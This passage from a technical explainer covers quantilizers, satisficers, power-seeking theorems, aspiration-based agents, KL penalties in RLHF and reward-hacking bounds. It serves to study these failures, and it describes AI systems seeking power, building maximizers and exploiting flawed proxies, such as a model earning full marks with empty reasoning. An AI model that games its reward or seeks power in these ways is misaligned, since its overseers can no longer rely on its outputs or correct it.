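| Always plan 3 | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| Always plan 4 | 8 | 2 | 14.3 |
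| Evenly among plans 1 to 4 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 25 |
| Always plan 1 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Samples from D until a plan passes | 10.1 | 4.7 | 6.7 |

The agent that always takes plan 1 behaves exactly like a maximizer. The definition of a satisficer does not involve the base distribution D, so the density ratio has no upper bound. If people take some acceptable action one time in a billion, a satisficer may take it every time.

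MIRI mentions the well-known objection that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since maximizing is an extremely effective way to satisfice. Suppose that one time in a million, the traders hand the firm's account to a program that earns 100 by any means available. This easily passes a threshold of 8. A satisficer might find this option early, because the same program would pass almost any threshold on almost any task.

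### Sampling restores the bound

The last agent in the table draws plans from D and takes the first acceptable one. This is the rewind-and-repeat procedure from the discussion of best-of-n sampling, so the agent is a quantilizer with q equal to the share of D that passes the threshold. With a threshold of 8, that share is 0.15, and the agent's expected hidden cost is at most 6.7 times D's. The agent hands over the account about one time in 150,000.

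The correspondence also works in reverse, though a quantilizer may need two thresholds. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 includes only part of plan 4, so it behaves like an agent that uses a threshold of 8 three sevenths of the time and a threshold of 10 otherwise, sampling from D in both cases.

Choosing at random is not enough if the agent doesn't sample from D. Suppose someone lists 97 versions of plan 1 that differ only in the minute when selling starts. A satisficer that chooses uniformly among acceptable options now picks one of these versions 97 percent of the time, and its average damage rises from 13.5 to 48.5. An agent that samples from D is unaffected, because the 97 versions together have the same 1 percent probability that plan 1 had.

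Even with sampling, a designer who sets the threshold controls q only indirectly. Raising the threshold shrinks q, the share of D that passes, which raises the limit on cost.

| Threshold | Share of D that passes (q) | Average proxy utility | Limit on cost, as a multiple of D's | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 7.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 12 | 12.5 | 7.0 |
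| 12 | 0.04 | 14 | 25 | 14 |
| 13 | 0.01 | 20 | 100 | 50 |

Raising the threshold from 12 to 13 quadruples the limit, because only plan 1 and handing over the account still pass. At a threshold of 21, plan 1 fails too, so the agent keeps drawing until it hands over the account, and the limit is a million times D's cost.

The limit can also rise while the threshold stays the same. If the market turns quiet and only one ordinary plan in a thousand earns 8, the satisficer's limit rises to 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.15 would keep its limit of 6.7 and earn less.

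A designer can keep the threshold and fix this by making the agent do nothing if, say, 20 draws produce no acceptable plan. Every action other than doing nothing is then at most 20 times as likely as under D, by the argument used for best-of-n sampling. On an ordinary day, the agent finds an acceptable plan 96 percent of the time. On the quiet day, it does nothing 98 percent of the time, which is not very useful but is safe if doing nothing is safe.

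### Retargetable decision-makers

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raises a different concern about satisficers. Earlier work by Turner and others showed that, in certain environments, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. The 2022 paper shows that the same tendency appears in agents that aren't optimal, as long as changing their goal can redirect their choices.

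The simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible utility functions. A maximizer chooses death when death is worth 10. Swapping death's utility with the cherry's makes the maximizer choose the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's makes it choose the apple. Each utility function that favors death therefore has two counterparts that favor survival.

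In general, let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let θ be whatever sets the agent's goal, such as its utility function. The agent is retargetable from A to B in n ways if n permutations turn every version of θ that favors A into n versions that favor B, and different permutations never produce the same version. The theorem then follows by counting. Among all the permuted versions of θ,

(number that favor B) ≥ n · (number that favor A)

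where favoring B means that the agent is more likely to choose an outcome in B than one in A.

Turner and Tadepalli proved that this applies to any agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options, if B contains n copies of A in a precise sense. Such agents include maximizers, minimizers and satisficers, which choose with equal probability among the options that reach their threshold. How strongly a satisficer favors survival depends on its threshold.

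| Threshold | Versions that favor survival | Ties | Versions that favor death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 12 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0, every outcome is acceptable, so the agent survives two times in three whatever its utility function. At 7, the agent is a maximizer. At 12, nothing is acceptable and the theorem holds trivially. The paper works through a threshold of 3, and a caption gives the share of versions that strictly favor survival as two thirds. For the satisficer, the share is one third, and in the other four versions the agent chooses death half the time. The theorem still holds because ties count for neither side. It guarantees that at least n/(n + 1) of the versions favor B or tie.

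Averaged over the six versions, the agent survives two thirds of the time at each of the first three thresholds, the same rate as an agent that ignores utility and picks an outcome at random. The agent tends to survive because two of the three outcomes require survival, and a moderate threshold does not remove that tendency.

The ratio can be much larger in bigger environments. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent that leaves the first room can reach far more final screens than one that stays, so a maximizer will leave under most ways of assigning rewards to final screens. The learning algorithm DQN is not retargetable in this way, because it explores too poorly to leave the room under any of the rewards considered. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable, since a useful general agent is one that people can direct to many tasks. This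 resembles the safety-capability dilemma, with flexibility in place of optimization strength.

The theorem covers quantilizers only when their base distribution is uniform over the available outcomes. Choosing uniformly among outcomes is very different from taking random actions. The paper's example is the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and randomly turning the steering wheel. A base distribution drawn from human behavior can reverse the result. If D gives the first of three outcomes a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses the first outcome at least 60 percent of the time under all six utility functions.

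The density cap explains why, because it holds for any utility function and any number of outcomes an action makes possible. The cap depends on the probability of those outcomes under D, whereas the retargetability theorem depends on how many there are.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that we can learn very little about a particular agent from such counts. An agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down, whatever agents with permuted values would do. Thorstad also replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most permutations favor entering it. Either designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sophisticated agent would treat all those states as much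 the same, in which case counting them is not a good guide to its behavior.

Thorstad mainly targets the earlier theorem about optimal agents, but the Dreamland objection also applies to satisficers. It works the same way as listing 97 versions of plan 1. The count would be informative if designers' mistakes resembled random permutations of the right utility function, but neither theorem shows that they do. Even then, keeping options open falls far short of disempowering humanity. Thorstad points out that money helps with most human goals, yet most people wouldn't rob a bank, because they also care about other things. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove that people will build AI that seeks power over the world.

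### Aiming at a target

A threshold sets a minimum but no maximum. The SatisfIA project, led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that aim at a target instead. In the simplest version, the user chooses a number E, called the aspiration, and the agent must make the expected total of some measured quantity equal to E.

Hitting a target is no safer in itself than passing a threshold. An agent can reach any feasible target by randomizing between the policy with the highest expected total and the one with the lowest. *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* gives the example of an AI tasked with returning the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level, which might randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. A trading agent could match the traders' average profit of 4.51 by taking plan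 1 about 22.6 percent of the time and plan 10 otherwise. This would do 11.3 of damage, compared with the traders' 1.0.

The project's algorithm is meant to allow less extreme choices. The agent first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each state and after each action. At each step, it picks two candidate actions, one at or below the target and one at or above it, and randomizes between them so that the average equals the target. After observing the result, it sets a new target at the same relative position in the new feasible range.

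In the post's example, an agent wants 2.5 apples on average. Public transportation gets it to the market two times in three, and once there it can buy three apples or six. Taking public transportation can therefore yield anywhere from 2 to 4 apples on average, and 2.5 is a quarter of the way up that range. If the agent reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75, so it buys three apples with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4. It comes home with 0, 3 or 6 apples with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, for an average of exactly 2.5.

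The post proves that the expected total equals the target if the target is feasible and the agent's model of the world is correct. The proof works backward from the end of the task. The randomization preserves the average at each choice, and the rescaling preserves it across the possible results of each action.

The theorem doesn't restrict which candidates the agent picks, so it also covers the agent that alternates between plans 1 and 10. Drawing the candidates from D bounds the expected damage of a single decision. Suppose the agent draws one plan from the part of D above the target and one from the part below. Each plan's density ratio is then at most 1 divided by the share of D on its side of the target. For a target of 4.51, the shares are 0.4 and 0.6, so the expected damage is at most 2.5 times the traders'. A target of 15 would leave only 1 percent of D above it (ignoring the handover)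 and raise the bound to 100 times the traders' damage.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. For example, the user might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The acceptable combinations form a convex set, and the agent must bring the expected totals inside it. At each step the agent picks one candidate action freely, picks others that can correct for it, and gives the free choice as much probability as the target set allows.

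The researchers proved that this succeeds whenever the goal is feasible, provided the environment is finite and never returns to an earlier state, and the agent knows its probabilities. They also proved that the computation at each step grows linearly with the number of actions and polynomially with the number of quantities. They could not prove how long it takes to find the reference policies that the method starts from, though their experiments suggest the time is manageable.

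The guarantee can include safety requirements. A user could demand at least a 90 percent chance of filling an order and at most a 1 percent chance of triggering a trading halt. The agent will meet both demands if the model is right and they can be met together. But this works only for harms that the user can name and the model can predict, so it does not limit the hidden cost c.

For unnamed harms, Dima and colleagues offer heuristics for choosing among candidate actions. One is to choose at random, on the grounds that a random action is very unlikely to be "special in a harmful way". This is plausible if harmful actions are a small share of the list, but the 97 versions of plan 1 show how easily that condition can fail. Another is to avoid states with a high "disordering potential", meaning states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable if it tried or malfunctioned.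 The agent can calculate this potential exactly, as the largest possible entropy of future events, but no theorem connects it to harm, and a disastrous but orderly state would have a low disordering potential.

These criteria matter for retargetability. If an agent simply picked the outcome closest to its target, its choice would depend only on expected utilities, so Turner and Tadepalli's theorem would apply. An agent that also weighs disorder does not meet that condition, but this doesn't show that it will avoid seeking power.

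The remaining heuristic favors actions that keep the KL divergence from a default policy low. The agent might learn this policy by watching people do similar tasks. It has to choose its candidates before it knows its own final probabilities, so it uses an estimate of the divergence. Dima and colleagues recommend combining the criteria into a score that makes some actions more likely than others, rather than minimizing any one criterion, because an agent that pushed a safety measure to its limit would be optimizing another proxy.

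## Bounds for policies penalized for leaving a base model

Dima and colleagues treat a low KL divergence from a default policy as one heuristic among several, but language model developers have made it a standard part of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model then trains to score highly on the reward model. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that trains on this score alone may learn to exploit the reward model's errors, so developers typically subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with.

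In this setting, D is the base model's distribution of answers and U is the reward model's score. The developers want the policy P that maximizes

E_P[U] − β · KL(P‖D)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the KL divergence for a whole answer is a sum over its tokens. A total of 2 nats in a 1,000-token answer leaves an average of only 0.002 nats per token.

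### The best policy under a KL penalty

The policy that maximizes this expression has a simple form:

P\*(a) = D(a) · e^(U(a)/β) / Z

Here Z is the average of e^(U/β) under D, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see that P\* is best, substitute it into the definition of KL divergence. For any policy P,

E_P[U] − β · KL(P‖D) = β · ln Z − β · KL(P‖P\*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, and the second is never positive. The right side is therefore largest when P equals P\*.

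This agent still randomizes, unlike one that takes the single action with the best total score. But its density ratio grows exponentially with the proxy score, whereas a quantilizer's ratio never exceeds 1/q. The table compares the two on the ten trading plans.

| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Largest density ratio | Average proxy utility | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the traders | 0 | 1 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
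| KL penalty, β = 10 | 0.07 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| KL penalty, β = 5 | 0.47 | 16 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.4 | 0.92 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| KL penalty, β = 3 | 2.04 | 53 | 14.2 | 27 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 2.05 | 10 | 11.2 | 6.0 |

The last two policies have almost the same KL divergence from D. The penalized agent has the higher average proxy utility, because no policy with the same KL divergence can exceed its average. It also does more than four times the damage, because it takes plan 1 more than half the time.

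If the proxy's scores span a range of width w, no density ratio under P\* can exceed e^(w/β). With a bounded proxy, the penalty therefore gives the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer, but usually a much weaker one. At β = 3, it guarantees only that the trading agent's damage is at most 786 times the traders' damage. The guarantee also assumes that training finds P\* exactly.

### Which developers still use the penalty

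By 2026 the penalty was no longer universal. Developers now train many models on problems whose answers a program can check, and they often leave the penalty out. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, gives two reasons. A model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway, and the system replaces the learned reward model, which is prone to reward hacking, with a rule that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

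*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, calls removing the penalty "a common practice" and reports that it did not lead to over-optimization. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Frontier Learning* (2026) also set β to zero, except that the longest runs in *Frontier Learning* use β = 0.0001 for stability. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) adds that dropping the penalty saves the memory needed to hold a second copy of the model.

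Other developers keep the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) retains it but reports that the best strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with peer review, uses a weight of 0.1 to prevent over-optimization. A stronger penalty makes sense there because scientific merit is much harder to check than a mathematical answer.

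Removing the penalty can also cause problems unrelated to a bad proxy. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without the penalty, and a penalty weight of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. In *APO* (2025), a model trained without the penalty did better on a reasoning benchmark for most of training but then declined, which the researchers attribute to forgetting. The model also did worse on general benchmarks.

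When answers are scored only as right or wrong, even a tiny penalty greatly changes the best policy in theory. With any β above zero, the best policy keeps the correct answers in the same proportions as D, so no answer becomes more than 1/p times likelier, where p is the base model's success rate. This policy resembles a satisficer that samples from D. With β = 0, every policy that always succeeds is equally good, including one that always gives the same bizarre but correct answer. Such a policy resembles a satisficer with no bound. In practice, training stops well before reaching either kind of policy.

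A program that checks answers can still be a flawed proxy. The visual-reasoning model sometimes earned full marks while leaving its reasoning section empty. When the researchers added a reward for length, some answers just contained extra empty sections.

### What a KL limit guarantees about rare events

The theorems that follow depend on a policy's final KL divergence from the base model, so they apply with or without a penalty. A low divergence gives only a weak guarantee that rare disasters stay rare.

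Set β = 1 in the identity above and replace U with any function f. Since KL(P‖P\*) is never negative,

E_P[f] ≤ KL(P‖D) + ln E_D[e^f]

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use this inequality to limit how much reward a policy can gain. It also limits how likely a policy can make a rare event. Let ε be the event's probability under D, and let f be ln(1/ε) if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The left side is then the new probability of the event times ln(1/ε). On the right, e^f is 1/ε with probability ε and 1 otherwise, so its average is 2 − ε, which is less than 2. Dividing by ln(1/ε) gives

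P(event) ≤ (KL(P‖D) + ln 2) / ln(1/ε)

If an event has a base probability of one in a billion and the policy's KL divergence is 2 nats, the ceiling is 2.69/20.7, or about 13 percent. A policy can come close to this ceiling. A policy that causes the event 11.4 percent of the time, and otherwise behaves exactly like D, has a KL divergence of 2.0 nats.

A cap of e² (about 7.4) on density ratios would instead limit the event's probability to about 7 in a billion. Any policy that obeys this cap has a KL divergence of at most 2 and a chi-squared divergence of at most 6.4, so a single policy could meet all three limits compared in the table.

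| Base probability of the event | Ceiling with density ratios up to e² | Ceiling with chi-squared up to 6.4 | Ceiling with KL up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 0.74% | 8.1% | 39% |
| 1 in a million | 7.4 in a million | 0.25% | 19% |
| 1 in a billion | 7.4 in a billion | 0.008% | 13% |
| 1 in a trillion | 7.4 in a trillion | 0.00025% | 9.7% |

Making the disaster a billion times rarer in the base model lowers the KL ceiling only from 39 percent to 10 percent, because the ceiling depends on the logarithm of the base probability. If a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance under the base model, keeping its chance under the policy to one in a million would require a KL limit of about 0.000006 nats, which would leave the policy almost indistinguishable from D.

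The KL bound is just as loose for useful events. If D solves a problem one time in a billion, a policy with a KL divergence of 2 nats from D could solve it 11 percent of the time, which would require a density ratio of more than 100 million. A KL limit therefore gives only weak support for both halves of the safety-capability dilemma, because a policy that obeys it may be far more capable than D and also far more dangerous.

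Whether the best penalized policy P\* makes the disaster this likely depends on the proxy. The density ratio rises above 100 million only for an answer that scores at least 18.5β above the base model's average. If the reward model never gives a score that high, the disaster stays much rarer than the ceiling allows.

### When the proxy's errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine what happens when extreme scores do occur. They write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx). The Pareto distribution is heavy-tailed, and the normal distribution is light-tailed.

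Their first theorem is that if the proxy is heavy-tailed under D, some policies have an average proxy score as high as you like and a KL divergence from D as close to zero as you like. The proof is to pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above it to c/t, for some constant c, while keeping the relative probabilities the same on each side of the threshold. Answers above the threshold then add at least about c to the average, however high t is.

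The KL divergence this requires differs between proxies. The table uses c = 10 and compares a proxy that exceeds t with probability 1/t² to one that exceeds t with probability e^(−t). The average score rises by about 20 for the first and 10 for the second.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
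| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the policy can get the same benefit from rarer and rarer answers while adding almost no KL divergence from the base model. No penalty weight β, however large, prevents this.

These policies barely change the average true utility, V, if V is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that this average then approaches the base model's as the KL divergence goes to zero. For example, if V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.00015 can change its average by at most 0.017. They use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for an enormous proxy score with no gain in utility. The outcome is useless rather than disastrous only because the assumption about V rules out rare and extremely harmful answers.

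The theorem also applies to language models, because the reward depends only on the finished text and the model can produce any distribution over texts. But it shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed β would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which might still raise V. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a target value. When the proxy score is already very high, a policy can raise it further at the same divergence by making its reward hacking more extreme and lowering the quality of its other answers.

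#### When loosening the penalty helps

In the positive result, V and X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit. The best policy's true utility then grows without limit as β falls toward zero.

The best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the base model by e^(U/β), which is e^(V/β) times e^(X/β). When the true utility V and the error X are independent and normally distributed, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V, so V rises exactly as much as if the developers had used the true utility as the reward. The error only increases the KL divergence. If V and X both have a standard deviation of 1 and β = 1/3, the policy gains 3 in true utility and 3 in error, with a KL divergence of 9 nats. Without the error, the same gain in V would need only 4.5 nats.

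Kwa and colleagues proved similar results for a satisficer that samples from D. If the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average of V returns to its level under D as the threshold rises, because a very high total nearly always comes from an extreme error rather than an unusually good answer. Sampling from D still limits the agent's expected harm, but raising the threshold eventually stops making the agent more useful.

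The independence assumption is hard to weaken. Suppose V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy is exact except for mediocre answers, those with V between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with variance 4. The error is light-tailed and has mean zero at every value of V. Yet as the threshold for accepting an answer rises, the average V of accepted answers still goes to 0, because almost all of the highest scores belong to mediocre answers with large positive errors.

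#### Measuring the tails of reward models

To find out which theorem applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat with Starling alone. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the chatbot's texts were roughly normally distributed. The distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

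A sample of 16,000 texts contains little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The chatbot was so unlikely to produce the best one that a policy using it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. That policy would raise the average score by only about 0.026, far less than it could gain by sampling ordinary texts and keeping the best.

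This is fairly good evidence that the penalty made those two models hard to exploit through extreme scores. It is weaker evidence about rewards in general, because the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences and a light-tailed score does not strictly imply a light-tailed error. Also, some natural rewards, such as financial returns, are heavy-tailed. A developer could cap a trading system's reward to remove the tail, but the system would then have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

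### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues give a lower bound on true reward that compares how often policies visit states. They assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the base policy, with no assumption about tails.

The proof first rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under D. Let Ũ be the rescaled proxy, V the rescaled true reward, and W = Ũ − r · V. Under D, W has mean 0 and variance 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r².

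If L is the density ratio P/D, the average of W under P is E_D[L · W]. Since W averages zero under D, this equals E_D[(L − 1) · W]. The average of (L − 1)² under D is the chi-squared divergence χ², so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_P[W] ≤ √((1 − r²) · χ²)

The left side is g − r · E_P[V], where g is the policy's gain in proxy reward. Rearranging gives the bound:

E_P[V] ≥ (g − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

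The bound guarantees an improvement over the base policy only if g is greater than √(1 − r²) times √χ². By the same inequality, g is at most √χ². So the policy must achieve more than 60 percent of the largest proxy gain that its divergence allows when r = 0.8, and more than about 87 percent when r = 0.5. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed an environment in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound guarantees no improvement for any policy.

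A single rare disaster can also greatly reduce the correlation. For the ten trading plans, r is only 0.05, because most of the variation in true value comes from the damage done by plan 1. If plan 1 did no damage, r would be 0.98. A designer who estimated r from 50 days of trading would have a 61 percent chance of never seeing plan 1, and would probably conclude that the proxy was excellent.

#### How KL and chi-squared penalties compare in experiments

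In theory, a chi-squared penalty protects much better than a KL penalty, because it grows exponentially with the logarithm of the density ratio, while the KL penalty grows only linearly. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in five environments, including the insulin simulation. In traffic control, the proxy rewards average speed, so cars trained on it block the on-ramps to keep the highway clear. In pandemic control, the proxy omits the political cost of restrictions. A simulated gardening robot gets extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. For the chatbot, the proxy is a small reward model, and a larger one stands in for the true reward.

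The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, different actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, different actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
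| KL, different visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, different visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | – | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Chi-squared did clearly better than KL only in the tomato garden. In the insulin simulation, with penalties on visits, the two were nearly equal (−47.6 thousand against −48.9 thousand), but the researchers found that the chi-squared penalty on visits worked over a wider range of weights.

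The small gap is consistent with the theory, because the ceilings in the table are for the worst possible policy with a given divergence, and five runs of a simulation are unlikely to reveal a disaster that the base policy causes once in a billion actions.

In the pandemic results, most of the possible improvement over the base policy evidently required behaving unlike it. The best penalized policy, whose penalty depended only on which states it visited, scored −10.24, while a policy trained on the true reward scored −2.65.

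#### The worst case over correlated proxies

Liu and colleagues turned the correlation assumption into an exact worst case. Their result follows from splitting the true reward instead of the proxy. Write V = r · Ũ + W′, where W′ is uncorrelated with Ũ and has variance 1 − r². Split L − 1 in the same way, into g · Ũ and a remainder whose average square is χ² − g². Multiplying the two gives

E_P[V] = r · g + E_D[remainder · W′]

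An adversary minimizes the last term by choosing W′ to point opposite the remainder, which gives the worst case r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

This is positive when g is greater than √(1 − r²) · √χ², which is the same condition as for the older bound. The newer bound therefore guarantees an improvement for the same policies, but the guaranteed improvement is often larger.

The formula also gives a guarantee at any positive correlation for a policy whose density ratio rises linearly with the proxy score. The remainder is then zero, and the true reward improves by exactly r · g. A trading agent would follow such a policy if it chose each plan with probability proportional to the plan's base probability times its profit. It would earn 6.57 and do 2.94 of damage, for a true value of 3.63. The traders' true value is 3.51, so the guaranteed improvement is only 0.12.

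Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximize the worst case directly. The table gives the worst-case scores at the correlation they used for training. The unit is one standard deviation of reward under the base policy, which scores 0.

| Environment | Laidlaw and colleagues' method | Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | −27.5 | −1.7 |
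| Chatbot | −1.8 | −0.10 |

The new method did much better, but all its worst-case scores are below the base policy's. A designer who knew only the correlation could not be sure that either method would improve on the base policy. In traffic control, both methods beat the base policy on the true reward, and the older one gained more (16.9 standard deviations against 12.7).

Knowing more about the true reward improves the guarantee. When Liu and colleagues assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights, such as speed and the distance between cars, the worst case rose to 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulation, both above the base policy. The worst case fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the true reward used features that the training had left out, so the guarantee depended on how complete the list of features was.

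In practice, both methods estimate density ratios with a neural network, and policies trained by the older method sometimes visited states that the base policy never visits, where neither theorem applies. Training the network more thoroughly roughly halved these visits in the traffic simulation. The researchers have no principled way to choose r and suggest starting with a moderate value.

### Measured over-optimization

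Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) made the classic measurements of what happens as a policy moves away from its base model. According to Aouad and colleagues, they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained proxy reward models on its judgments. As the KL divergence K from the base model grew, the gold reward first rose in proportion to √K, then leveled off or fell.

These curves conflict with Kwa and colleagues' positive theorem if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails, because answers with large errors often have features that people dislike.

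The later part of the curve depends on how much the proxy has learned. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the proxy learns from M comparisons and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

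σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The first limit comes from the same inequality as the rare-event bound. Taking f to be t times the reward above average bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ · √(2K). It grows in the same way as the gain for a quantilizer on a normally distributed score, with K in place of ln(1/q). The second limit holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the policy has no information about the rest. The researchers also constructed datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of the combined limit, even when the raters' judgments are noisy.

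For example, with 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the second limit takes over at about 13.3 nats, where the gain is at most 5.2σ. A best-of-n sampler would need about 1.6 million drafts to get that far from D. Doubling the maximum gain would take more than 10^22 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend raising the KL budget no faster than the logarithm of the amount of data, since a larger budget risks over-optimization.

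Their experiment used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and collected up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained between 97 and 99 percent of the variation in performance, for both best-of-n sampling and policies of the form P\*. This strongly supports the average trend. But a model with independent, normally distributed rewards contains no rare disasters, so a KL budget that suits it may be far too loose where such disasters are a concern.

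A variant of best-of-n sampling can also closely match a KL-penalized policy. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyzes a sampler that draws n answers from D and picks one at random, giving higher-scoring answers exponentially more weight. For non-negative, bounded rewards, its average reward is lower than P\*'s by at most a fraction (C − 1)/(C − 1 + n), where C bounds the density ratios of P\*. For the trading agent with β = 3, C is 53, so with 1,000 draws the sampler's average reward is within 5 percent of P\*'s. Like ordinary best-of-n, the sampler keeps every density ratio at or below n.

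Soft best-of-n also helps when the reward model is poor. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) proves an upper bound on how much true reward ordinary best-of-n loses, and this bound grows with the reward model's largest error. The bound for soft best-of-n is lower when the reward model is over-optimized. In the paper's experiments, ordinary best-of-n over-optimized a weak reward model, and soft best-of-n did so less.

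## Learned imitators and agents that defer to a mentor

Every bound on a penalized policy compares the agent with its base model. For a language model, the base is a network trained to predict text written by people. Developers rely on this network because they trust the people and hope it imitates them closely enough. But an agent can stay very close to the network and still behave very differently from the people.

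### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, give a two-line counterexample. A trusted person never takes a certain action, while the imitator and the agent both take it with the same small probability. If that probability is 1 percent, then

KL(person‖imitator) = −ln(0.99) ≈ 0.01

KL(agent‖imitator) = 0

KL(agent‖person) = ∞

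The imitator is excellent by the usual measure and the agent copies it exactly, but the agent still does something the person never would. The example works for any probability above zero, so a more accurate imitator doesn't help unless it is perfect.

The problem is the direction of the KL divergence. An imitator learns from what the person did, so training lowers KL(person‖imitator), which is an average over the person's actions. This divergence becomes very large if the imitator rules out something the person does, but it barely rises if the imitator gives a little probability to something the person never does. The agent's safety depends instead on an average over the agent's own actions, and a strong optimizer will favor actions to which the imitator gives too much probability and the proxy gives a high score.

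Density ratios behave slightly better than KL divergence, because they multiply:

P(a)/person(a) = P(a)/imitator(a) × imitator(a)/person(a)

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps the first factor at or below 10. If the second factor never exceeded 2, the agent's expected hidden cost would be at most 20 times the person's. But ordinary training doesn't limit the second factor, which is infinite in the counterexample.

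### What a Bayesian imitator can't rule out

Cohen and colleagues used an ideal case to test whether a good enough imitator would give forbidden actions a negligible probability. Their imitator starts with a list of every computable way the person might behave. Each entry is a program with prior weight 2^−length, where the length is in bits, so simple patterns start with more weight. The imitator updates the weights as it watches the person, and predicts with the weighted average of the whole list. This method is called Solomonoff induction. No computer can run it exactly, but theorists use it as a model of very careful and open-minded prediction.

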